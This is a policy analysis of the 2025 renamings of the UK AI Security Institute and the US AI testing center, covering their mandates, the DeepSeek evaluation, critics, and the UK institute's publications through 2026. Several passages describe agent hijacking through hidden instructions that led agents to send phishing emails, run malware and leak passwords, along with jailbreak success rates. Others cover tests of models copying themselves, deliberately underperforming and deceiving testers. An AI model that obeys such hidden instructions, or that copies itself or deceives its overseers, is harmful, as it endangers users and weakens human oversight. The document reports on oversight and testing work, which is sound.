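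| Bias and free speech | Openly excluded | Not among the tasks; "censorship" criticized |
| Security partners | Dstl, LASR, the NCSC | Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the Intelligence Community |
| Foreign models | Test models from everywhere | Two of the six tasks |
| Regulation | Planned testing law delayed | Center to oppose foreign rules |
| Publication of results | Kyle: "we can't discuss these results publicly" | No instruction |

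The two governments agreed most closely on weapons and hacking, which both institutes had tested from the start, but they differed on the purpose of the testing. Kyle wanted it to build trust in AI, which gives a tester a reason to find faults in any company's product. Lutnick asked his center to strengthen American AI companies and to assess their foreign rivals as threats. The center's security program therefore had an industrial purpose, which was reflected in its name.

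That mixture creates a risk of selective publication. Publishing bad news about a Chinese model can serve both of the center's aims. Publishing bad news about an American model might help security, but it would also help foreign competitors and regulators.

### What the AI Action Plan added

*America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which the White House published in July, gave the center many more assignments. Formally these were recommendations to federal agencies, though NIST has since described them as directions from the President. The main assignment was to lead tests of frontier models for national-security risks, working with the developers and with agencies that had relevant expertise. The White House added radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons to Lutnick's list, and reasoned that dangers found in American models would show what foreign adversaries would soon have.

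Several of the assignments tied the center to the intelligence agencies more closely than anything Lutnick had announced. The White House wanted it to:

- work with intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and White House offices to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects
- advise the Director of National Intelligence's office on a standard for AI assurance within the intelligence agencies
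- help write technical standards for high-security data centers, for military and intelligence use
- join defense, homeland-security and intelligence officials in helping AI companies protect themselves from hackers and disloyal insiders

NIST specializes in measurement, which includes testing downloaded models. The first item stands out because deciding which foreign projects deserve attention and circulating intelligence about them are much closer to an intelligence agency's work. The plan does not show how much of this the center went on to do.

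Other assignments encouraged openness. The center was to host meetings at least twice a year for federal agencies and outside researchers to share methods for evaluating AI, and to help publish guidelines for agencies to run their own tests. It was also to work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on making AI systems easier to understand and control. The center was thus still responsible for some research on control, although Lutnick had not included the subject among his "demonstrable risks."

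The White House gave only one explicit instruction to publish test results. It told the center to "conduct research and, as appropriate, publish evaluations" of Chinese frontier models for censorship and alignment with Communist Party talking points. The words "as appropriate" let officials decide whether to publish. The instruction appeared under the heading of free speech and American values. The White House did not mention publication for tests of models' weapons and hacking abilities.

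This work had started before the plan came out. Profit's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) reported on 10 July that the State and Commerce departments were asking Chinese models a standard set of questions in Chinese and English. A State Department official said the government might publish the results to raise awareness of the risks.

So both governments had moved away from studying social bias, but the US government had started studying political bias in foreign models. In the same part of the plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its general guidance on AI risk.

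### The DeepSeek evaluation

The center released its first major public work under the new mandate on 30 September 2025, an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It published a 69-page report, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarized the results.

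The center used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some were public, and others were private ones it had built with universities and federal agencies. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the testers ran DeepSeek's models on computers they controlled rather than through the company's online service. Any censorship they found was therefore part of the model itself, not the result of a filter on the company's website.

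NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a follow-up on another Chinese model, lists scores on eight of the public benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by the best American model, DeepSeek's best model, and gpt-oss, the only publicly downloadable American model in the comparison.

| Benchmark | Subject | Best US model | DeepSeek V3.1 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting software flaws | 66.7 (Opus 4) | 36.7 | 42.2 |
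| Cybench | Hacking challenges | 73.5 (GPT-5) | 40.0 | 49.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 66.7 (Opus 4) | 54.8 | 42.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 90.2 (Opus 4) | 89.0 | 85.5 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge in many languages | 87.7 (GPT-5) | 82.2 | 77.7 |
| GPQA | Advanced science | 86.9 (GPT-5) | 79.3 | 71.2 |
| SMT 2025 | Contest mathematics | 91.8 (GPT-5) | 86.2 | 82.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Contest mathematics | 91.9 (GPT-5) | 77.6 | 72.9 |

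Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." The scores support him on hacking and, to a lesser degree, on software, but the gap in general knowledge was about one point. DeepSeek's V3.1 also beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks and Opus 4 on three. In *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national-security think tank that wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, stressed DeepSeek's rapid improvement.

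The center found larger differences in security. In an agent-hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material, such as an email or a web page, that an AI agent reads while doing a job for its user. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. When the center used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

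NIST also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. The test had 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS. The absolute rates were low. According to Ticong, V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

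Another finding was that one American model performed about as well as DeepSeek at 35% lower cost on average across the 13 performance benchmarks, despite DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5-mini.

NIST's summary gave no results on biological or chemical weapons, two of Lutnick's three "demonstrable risks." On the third, hacking, NIST treated a high score on the Cybench benchmark as a sign of American superiority, though in 2024 the institute had used the same benchmark to judge how dangerous o1 might be if misused. Both uses are legitimate, since a model that can find flaws helps defenders as well as attackers. But NIST did not mention in the 2025 summary that GPT-5's lead in hacking might itself be a security concern.

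### Objections to the method

The most sweeping criticism came from Eric Hartford, who called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford develops open models with their safeguards removed, so he has a stake in the subject. Some of his specific objections are stronger than others.

Hartford complained, correctly, that nobody could reproduce results from the center's private benchmarks. But testers have good reason to keep some questions private, and the center also used public benchmarks that anyone can run. The objection matters most for the political questions, because no standard censorship test exists to check them against. Hartford also noted that the center had not tested American models for American bias. The evaluation can therefore show that DeepSeek's models favor one government's account of events, but not whether they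 are more politically biased overall than American models.

Hartford also accused NIST of blurring the difference between DeepSeek's own app, which sends data to China, and a downloaded model, which sends nothing to the company. He is right that NIST's evidence does not show that the models spy on their users or contain backdoors. But hijacking is a separate danger, because an agent that follows a stranger's hidden instructions can give away a password no matter who owns the computer it runs on.

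His claim that the center had compared DeepSeek with no other open models was weaker, because the comparison included gpt-oss, which is open. Still, a single American open model gives little basis for comparison. The center left out Meta's Llama and France's Mistral, which might have shown whether weak safeguards are typical of open models. Hansen (2025) pointed out that the center also left out xAI's Grok, so "U.S. models" meant the products of two companies.

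The jailbreaking result needs the most caution. Companies can train their models to resist well-known techniques, and models trained this way will do better on a test that uses one. In 2024 the British institute's own attack prompt got past Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards in most attempts. The gap between 94% and 8% is good evidence that DeepSeek had done less to protect its models against common attacks, but it does not show that American models would withstand a skilled attacker.

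The findings also went out of date quickly. DeepSeek released a newer model, V3.2-Exp, in the same week as the report, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025). By spring 2026 the center had published a new evaluation that reversed its finding on price. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the center found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to use than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks.

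### Whose results the center published

The DeepSeek report's presentation was slanted, but it included enough data for outsiders to do their own analysis, and Hartford and the think tank drew opposite conclusions from the same numbers. In December 2025 the center published its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The center found the model only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. The model matched about 26% of party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English. The center had expanded its set of political questions since September, and it warned readers not to compare the new scores with the old ones.

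Both evaluations covered Chinese models that anyone could already download, so the center had no developer's secrets to protect and did not risk losing access to the models. NIST's list of the center's announcements includes no 2025 report on tests of an unreleased American model comparable to the long reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

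## How researchers and other countries' institutes responded in 2025

Most critics of the two renamings objected to what the institutes would study rather than what they would publish. Some worried that work on bias would suffer, some distrusted the new military partner, and others thought that accidents would go unexamined. Supporters expected narrower institutes to do better work on the most serious risks and to make fewer political enemies. Several other governments kept the word "safety" in their institutes' names.

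### Who would investigate bias

On the day of Kyle's announcement, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent London body that studies AI and society, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that the government had removed bias from the institute's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting the problem could turn the public against the technology. He told Meyer that the harms from bias, discrimination and loss of privacy were well established. On that view, the institute was dropping a subject with documented harms while keeping others, such as AI-assisted bioweapons, whose harms were still only predicted.

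Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, was more concerned with training data. He told The Independent that if the government stopped examining what data companies use to train their models, the largest internet platforms would decide what to use, and the public would not see how.

The institute had also edited its website. *The AI Security era has begun*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, relayed Politico's list of the changes. The institute had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" as a reason for evaluating models, and had removed references to "unequal outcomes" and to harming individual welfare. It had also replaced "public accountability" with keeping the public "safe and secure." The last edit bears on publication because being accountable to people, unlike keeping them safe, requires telling them something.

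By November, Rachovitsa (2025) had argued in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that both governments were erasing AI safety expertise along with the field's vocabulary. Rachovitsa, who teaches human rights law at the University of Nottingham, wrote that the two bodies now focused only on security risks. This overstates the British change, since the research agenda of May 2025 still covered effects on society. Her criticism of Lutnick's phrase "demonstrable risks" is more persuasive. She argued that risks nobody researches will stay speculative, so an institute that studies only risks already demonstrated will tend to miss new harms.

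Kyle replied for the government, in a letter to Onwurah, that other programmes would do the work, but he did not promise that they would test leading models. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025), MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argued that such testing matters because developers have to deal with bias in the model itself and should not leave it to the businesses that use the model. He welcomed the new name but thought that any AI testing institute should assess bias.

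Transformer defended the exclusion on tactical grounds, calling bias important but politically intractable for the near future. That may be a good reason for a testing body to avoid the subject, but it also supports Birtwistle's point that perhaps nobody in government would take up bias.

### The defence partnership

Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry. Her response focused on the partnership with Dstl, the defence laboratory. She saw it as a sign that the government was turning its attention to the use of advanced AI in defence and national security, just as major AI companies were announcing such uses for their models.

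Khlaaf argued that these models are themselves a security risk. They have weaknesses that hackers can exploit, and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data they were trained on. She welcomed the prospect that the institute might investigate these problems, but feared it would apply "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security and so approve systems before they were ready. She wanted independent testing to the standards of safety-critical engineering, insulated from partnerships with industry.

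The announcement only partly supports her reading. The government gave Dstl a role in studying dual-use science, which is a different question from whether a model is reliable enough for the armed forces to use. The agreement with Anthropic gives her concern about independence a firmer basis. A ministry that wants to buy a model could cite a government test as reassurance, even without a formal certificate.

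Khlaaf did not complain about secrecy. Her worry was lenient testing, although secrecy would make leniency harder for outsiders to detect.

### Accidents and loss of control

In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, objected to the shift because "security" usually implies an enemy. It noted that engineers speak of safety when a machine may be faulty and of security when someone may attack. It compared studying only the misuse of AI to checking an airplane's pilot and ignoring the airplane. A model that malfunctions while helping to run a water system, a power grid or a financial market could do great damage without any criminal involved.

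Researchers have tried to distinguish safety from security precisely. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) does so by intent, putting accidents under safety and deliberate attacks under security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) uses the British institute's renaming to explain the difference to Chinese engineers, whose language has one word, *anquan*, for both.

An AI model that deceives its testers is hard to place in this scheme. No person need intend harm, but the testers have to treat the model as an opponent trying to get around their checks. An institute can therefore study loss of control as either safety or security. Hogarth implied as much in a comment that Transformer quoted: "It's not just bad actors that might use AI to threaten our security." He said the institute still took seriously the problem of controlling systems that resemble artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning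 AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

The British AI Security Institute's later work supports Hogarth's view. Its May 2025 agenda continued to cover loss of control, and the institute was still publishing research on monitoring AI agents in July 2026. Ordinary malfunction got less attention, and the agenda came closest to addressing it in its plans on societal resilience.

The objection is stronger in the United States. In February 2025 the Center for AI Policy had said that the United States could safely adopt the British name if its institute kept working on both misuse and technical faults. Lutnick chose a different name and did not keep that balance, though the AI Action Plan later gave the renamed institute some research on control.

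Two later sources suggest a wider trend. Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*, reports that Kim Myuhng-joo, head of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, said in October 2025 that the leading institutes were moving from hypothetical threats posed by the models themselves to malicious use. This is an insider's impression, unsupported by a count of projects. *Position* (2026) points to the two renamings and the AI summits, whose themes went from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi. It argues that each change had its own cause, but that together they moved public attention away from checking models for catastrophic risks before release. This claim is about how governments present the work, and in Britain the presentation changed more than the tests did.

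### The case for a security name

Transformer thought critics had misunderstood the British change, which it called "a refocus on catastrophic and existential risks." It said there was overwhelming pressure in 2023 to include bias and ethics in AI safety, which made safety harder to advance because Republicans who disliked one part rejected all of it. Separating the two, it argued, would let governments build wider support for work on catastrophe. It also described the new name as mainly an attempt to please Trump.

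MacCarthy supported the renaming for nearly the opposite reason. He considers human extinction through AI a speculative distraction, and wrote that the word "safety" had made the institutes look like "hot-beds of concern about existential risk" when they were testing for practical dangers such as weapons and hacking. He expected the new name to marginalize work on existential risk, whereas Transformer expected it to protect that work, which is closer to what has happened in Britain.

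Both were right that severe risks had always been central to the testing, but that does not settle the argument about bias.

Another argument is that renaming the institutes saved them from closure. This applies mainly to the United States, where the administration was reportedly planning deep cuts at NIST in February 2025. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Fortune (2025) that eliminating the US institute would not make American companies more competitive. MacCarthy argued in a Brookings essay that the institute should become a permanent part of Trump's AI plan.

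The institute survived, but probably not because of its name. Less than a week before Lutnick's announcement, the administration planned to call it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). An early draft of the press release kept its responsibilities largely the same. If officials were willing to keep "safety" in the name in late May, the institute cannot have needed to drop the word to survive. The name they finally chose did not include "security" either.

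Industry support more likely explains why the institute survived. In February, before it was renamed, the institute chose Scale AI as its first authorized outside evaluator. Transformer took this as a sign that the institute would last, because a former Scale executive, Michael Kratsios, was helping to write Trump's AI policy. OpenAI also wanted the institute to continue, as a single "front door" to the federal government.

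The British institute was not in comparable danger, because the Labour government had promised to put it on a statutory footing. Its new name might have made the United States more willing to tolerate binding British rules. Transformer cited an interview Kyle gave The Times the weekend before the renaming, in which he said he was confident that Trump would not oppose a law making pre-release tests compulsory. Parliament had not passed such a law by early 2026.

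In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that governments should handle extreme AI risks separately from diversity and social harms, through channels that bring in both technical and security specialists. He thought that mixing the subjects would weaken the results on all of them, and that the Trump administration would more easily accept a narrow focus on the most advanced models.

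Earlier joint work, such as the NSA and CISA review of o1's hacking attempts, supports the argument that security agencies bring useful expertise. Their help also reduces openness, because people who work with classified information have to follow classification rules when they share what they know. Hogarth told UKAuthority that a "deepening partnership with the national security community" was part of the institute's next stage.

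Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation thought Britain had not changed its institute enough. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), she saw the security focus as continuing a preoccupation with narrow risks and proposed an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using AI.

### Continuity or a new purpose in Washington

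Paulo Carvao, a former IBM executive at Harvard Kennedy School, responded to Lutnick's announcement the next day. He thought it confirmed the administration's commitment to AI standards but moved the emphasis "from safety to secure innovation."

He was more critical a month later in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), which described a pivot from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to speed and global competition. The three conceded that a security approach is well documented and measurable, but called it "potentially narrow." They argued that safety commits a government to reducing harm more broadly and to considering long-term risks.

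They also argued that the administration had ignored civil society. The AI Action Plan drew 10,068 public comments. They classed 41% of those from large technology companies as favoring faster development with few limits, while close to 94% of civil society respondents focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety. The figures are good evidence that organized groups disagreed with the companies, but weaker evidence of what the general public thought, since people who write to the government about AI are not a random sample.

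Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI policy in the public interest, welcomed the continuity. When Britain renamed its institute in February, ARI's president, Brad Carson, had said that the "title above the door may change" but the work had to go on, MacKenzie reported in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*. Carson argued that safety and security depend on each other.

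In June, Carson said the survival of the US institute's core mission reflected support from both parties, industry and the public. MacKenzie noted that Trump's proposed budget would maintain funding for AI research. Carson was still concerned about whether Congress would give the center enough resources and authority.

The two readings are compatible because Carson was describing what the center would test, while Carvão and colleagues were describing whom the tests would serve. Most of the testing did continue, but Lutnick had also told the center to promote American dominance and resist foreign regulation.

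### Securitization theory

Political scientists use the term "securitization" for the process by which a government comes to treat something as a security problem. In this theory, someone with authority presents a danger as a threat to the survival of something valued, such as the nation. If the audience accepts the claim, the government can justify exceptional measures, including secrecy, that it otherwise could not. The theory applies whether or not the danger is real.

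Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to 25 texts on AI from US government bodies, technical organizations and the press. They labeled passages by theme and counted which themes occurred together, and then sorted the government texts using a framework with three categories:

- **Threat-based securitization** names an enemy, stresses urgency and justifies exceptional measures.
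- **Risk-based securitization** describes conditions that could lead to harm and justifies precautions, such as safety margins.
- **Normal politics** treats the issue as something to weigh against other goods.

Across all the texts, "security" occurred with "risk" 145 times and with "threat" 90 times. The researchers found that Biden's 2023 executive order used mainly the language of risk. They concluded that managing risks leads to more lasting and cooperative policy than identifying threats does. Their study concerns language, so it cannot show whether talk of threats makes agencies more secretive.

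The theory partly fits Kyle's announcement. At a security conference, he named criminals and hostile states as threats to the public. But he did not ask for exceptional powers, and only his remark about not discussing test results publicly resembles the exceptional measures the theory describes.

Lutnick's statements fit securitization theory less well. He described foreign AI as a threat, but he also accused others of using national security as a pretext for regulation and censorship. Securitization theorists give a similar warning about the misuse of security language.

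The order of events is also a problem for the theory. The British institute was withholding its biology results and requiring top-level vetting for a biology post before it changed its name, so the new name cannot have caused that secrecy. A defender of the theory could reply that securitization also happens through practice, when officials treat something as a threat without announcing it. By that standard, the biology work was a security matter by 2024, and the institute merely acknowledged this when it changed its name. But this version is harder to test, because almost any restriction would count as confirmation.

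*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the European Union and China, argues that securitization theory explains how AI reached the security agenda but not what each government then does about it. That depends on the established habits of its institutions. The distinction is useful for comparing Britain and the United States, which both adopted security language in 2025. Only the American center was later told to stop issuing public test reports, in June 2026.

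### Fears of secrecy and the evidence for them

Few of the critics in 2025 directly predicted that the institutes would classify more of their work. Dudfield called security and transparency "mutually reinforcing" and feared that the government was neglecting transparency. Carvão and colleagues warned that the United States was "accelerating past accountability" and asked the center to be open about how it set standards. None of the critics identified a test result that an institute had classified or withheld because the institute had a new name. They relied on the wording of announcements and web pages, which is reasonable evidence of the institutes' priorities but only weakly indicates what they did.

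Kyle's remark in Munich and the British institute's admission in May that it could not publish all its research objectives are better evidence, because they came from officials who knew what the institute was withholding. But neither shows how much more it withheld in 2025 than in 2024.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a later and fairly favorable assessment of the British institute, rates its accountability as "adequate," citing its evaluation reports, its free Inspect software and its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It also concludes that the renaming took civil society's concerns out of scope and left affected people with less opportunity to challenge the institute's work. Both judgments can be correct, because an institute can publish a lot without giving people a way to raise subjects it has stopped studying.

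An institute named for safety rather than security can also withhold its results, as South Korea's did. In January 2025, two months after the country's AI Safety Institute opened, The Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Director* reported that it would not disclose its evaluation results outside the institute. That made it less open about results than the British institute, which had been publishing some of its own since May 2024.

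### Institutes that kept "safety"

Most national institutes did not follow Britain in replacing "safety" with "security," although Transformer had predicted that others soon would. In a presentation, Korea AISI (2025) listed its counterparts abroad and marked only the British and American ones as renamed. Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea kept "safety."

South Korea had a legal reason to keep the word "safety." Its AI Basic Act, due to take effect in early 2026, provides for an "AI safety research institute," so dropping the word from the Korean name would mean amending the law. Kim, the Korean director, also defended the word on principle. Rachovitsa recounts that Kim, when asked about the tensions that the British and American policies had caused, answered that the institutes were doing science and that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear."

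In November 2025, after the UK and US institutes had dropped "safety" from their names, the Australian government announced an Australian AI Safety Institute. It is meant to evaluate new AI capabilities, share information and support timely action on risks, according to Ayres and Charlton's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*.

In *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, Kore and Dhawan reported a concern that institutes would divide into those that dealt only with security and those with broader mandates. The Korean case suggests a less clear division. CSIS complained in *AI Security Strategy and South Korea's Challenges* that the Korean institute, with 14 staff and a long list of duties, might be too small to look closely at defense and security risks. The institute has kept its name but has since agreed to work with the Institute for Security and Technology, an American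 think tank, on mapping AI and national security risks.

The word was more contentious in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement, the network (2024) said it was meant to begin a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety.

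The members discussed a new name in Vancouver in July 2025. The United States proposed replacing "Safety" with "Standards" and Britain proposed "Security," each matching the name of its own institute, according to *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair* (Goo, 2025). Japan, Singapore and South Korea objected, and the members put off the decision until December. They also chose the British institute's director to take over as chair from the United States, whose seat had been empty since Elizabeth Kelly resigned.

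American involvement in the network was already shrinking. Rachovitsa notes that the United States took no part in the network's second and third joint tests of AI models, both of which Britain helped to lead. In June, Kim told MLex, a regulatory news service, that the American reorganization would have little effect on the network.

The network's members settled on the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in San Diego in early December 2025, with Britain as coordinator. The British institute announced the change on 8 December, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025), and the government issued a press release the next day.

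Ministers said in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the new name reflected the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Kim told Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*, that the members needed to realign their priorities with rapid advances in AI. Yoo adds that the change followed British-led calls to drop the old name.

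The result looks like a compromise, although neither Kim nor the British government called it one. It contains none of the three words that members had argued over in July, and describes a method they could all agree on. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and continued work on shared guidance for testing AI, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

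## The UK institute after the renaming: publications and intelligence ties, 2025 to 2026

The AI Security Institute published more often after its renaming than before, and from November 2025 it again released test results on named models. It also moved closer to the intelligence agencies. A former GCHQ official ran it from the second half of 2025 until at least May 2026, and it worked with GCHQ's cyber defence arm on research and on the institute's own security. The British record supports the fear of closer ties much better than the fear of narrower publication, though nobody outside government can count the findings that the institute kept back.

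### What the institute published

The AI Security Institute's blog is the best running record of its public work, with 97 posts listed between February 2024 and 26 October 2026. The table counts each post once, by year and main subject, as judged from its title and summary. Undated posts are assigned the year of the posts next to them in the list. The last row contains posts about grants, partnerships and plans, regardless of the research they support, and reports that covered several subjects.

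| Main subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 26 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of AI, including alignment and monitoring | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Hacking | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Safeguards and attacks on models | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| People, society and crime | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Chemistry and biology | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Test methods and software | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Organisation news and reports on several subjects | 13 | 8 | 6 |
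| **Total** | **23** | **33** | **41** |

All but two of the 2025 posts came after Kyle's announcement. The institute published about two posts a month in 2024 and about four a month in 2026, but its technical staff grew faster over roughly the same period, from just over 30 researchers in May 2024 to more than 100. The blog has no separate entries for research papers, so these figures count public announcements and are only a rough guide to scientific output.

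Despite the word "security" in the institute's name, human control tied with test methods as its largest research subject in 2025 and came first in 2026. The turn towards security is clearest in its work on hacking, where it led the institute to publish more. The institute had tested models' hacking abilities since 2023 but published no posts mainly about the subject until 2026, when it published nine.

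Only two posts are about chemistry and biology, both from October 2026, although some earlier posts on test methods used the institute's science questions. No title or summary since the renaming mentions bias or discrimination, so the institute seems to have excluded these topics, as Kyle announced.

### Results on named models

The count gives a staff announcement the same weight as a long test report. Whether the public can learn how a particular product performed matters more for holding companies to account. Eight posts report planned tests of models named in the post's title or summary.

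| Date | Models | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the US institute | Several |
| December 2024 | o1, with the US institute | Several |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early Opus 4.5 | Alignment |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Hacking |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, with the US center | Hacking |
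| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Unsanctioned actions in simulations |

The institute published no post of this kind between 18 December 2024 and 26 November 2025. Yet its then director, Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that it tested more advanced systems in 2025 than ever before. Critics of a security framing would have predicted this combination of more testing and fewer named results.

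No official has explained the gap, and the renaming is only one possible cause. Both 2024 reports were joint work with the US institute, which by the spring of 2025 had lost its director and faced deep cuts, so the British institute may simply have lost its co-author. Companies may also have become less willing to have their results published.

The institute published five such posts in the first ten months of 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. By comparison, the joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had come out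 four weeks after that model's release. Soon after the Mythos findings, the institute reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations.

Ministers were warning the public about the same threat. On 15 April 2026, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, told business leaders that new models were becoming able to do hacking work that had once required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). A government that sees AI as a security threat can have good reasons to publicise the threat, as Sunak's government had before the Bletchley summit.

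However, each later post in the table focuses on one kind of ability, while each 2024 report covered several. None of the later posts deals mainly with chemistry and biology, or with how easily a named model's safeguards can be broken.

Some of that information reached the public through the press. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, told The New York Times in May 2026 that his team had got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The newspaper's reporter also watched four of the institute's experts get a chatbot to give instructions for producing anthrax. The newspaper agreed not to name that chatbot, for safety reasons.

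Companies also publish summaries of the institute's findings in system cards, the documents they release with new models. Neither table includes these summaries. Companies write the cards themselves, and readers cannot check a summary against the full findings unless the institute releases them. In September 2025, the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also left some of the explaining to companies, directing readers to accounts by Anthropic and OpenAI of how the British and American testers find weaknesses in their systems and help to fix them.

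### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The AI Security Institute's largest release of 2025, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, came out in December and names almost none of the models tested. It pools two years of tests on more than 30 systems and concentrates on language models released between 2022 and October 2025.

Most of its charts use a line that rises only when a model beats the best score so far, which shows how fast the whole field is advancing but not which company is ahead. On apprentice-level hacking tasks, the best models' success rate rose from under 9% in late 2023 to an average of 50%. In 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. The length of hacking tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026 the institute had found that it was doubling even faster.

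The institute also pooled its results in chemistry and biology, where it had withheld its scores for named models in 2024. The success rates it published for its self-copying tests rose from under 5% for the best model of early 2023 to over 60% for two models by summer 2025. It had not seen a model copy itself or deliberately underperform without prompting.

The AI Security Institute said it meant to illustrate trends, not to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers." It withheld the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. It did compare two models released six months apart, without identifying them, by measuring how long experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on many kinds of harmful request. The experts needed 10 minutes for the older model and more than seven hours for the newer one, "Model B".

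Pooling helps a tester that depends on companies' goodwill. A company risks little embarrassment by taking part, and the public still learns how quickly AI abilities are growing. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, called the report "the most robust public evidence from a government body so far" in the government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Her claim is plausible for evidence about trends, since few governments publish anything comparable.

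The Trends Report is much less useful to someone choosing a product, such as a hospital or a bank, because it doesn't identify which systems are easier to attack. The institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, but some systems failed against basic, widely available attacks, while others took specialists many hours to break. Buyers couldn't infer a system's resistance from its general ability either. Using data from a public attack competition, the institute found that ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and that the developer's effort mattered more. The report is less specific about safeguards than the institute was in November 2024, when it published exactly how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with harmful requests.

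### Research beyond weapons and hacking

The renamed institute's largest published experiment is a study of what makes conversational AI persuasive, which had more than 76,000 participants and appeared in the journal *Science* in December 2025. The New York Times summarised the finding as showing that chatbots can swing people's political opinions. Manipulating voters could be a national security matter if a hostile state did it, but the research also bears on advertising, campaigning and ordinary conversation. The study is therefore evidence against the claim, made by some critics in 2025, that the institute now dealt only with security risks.

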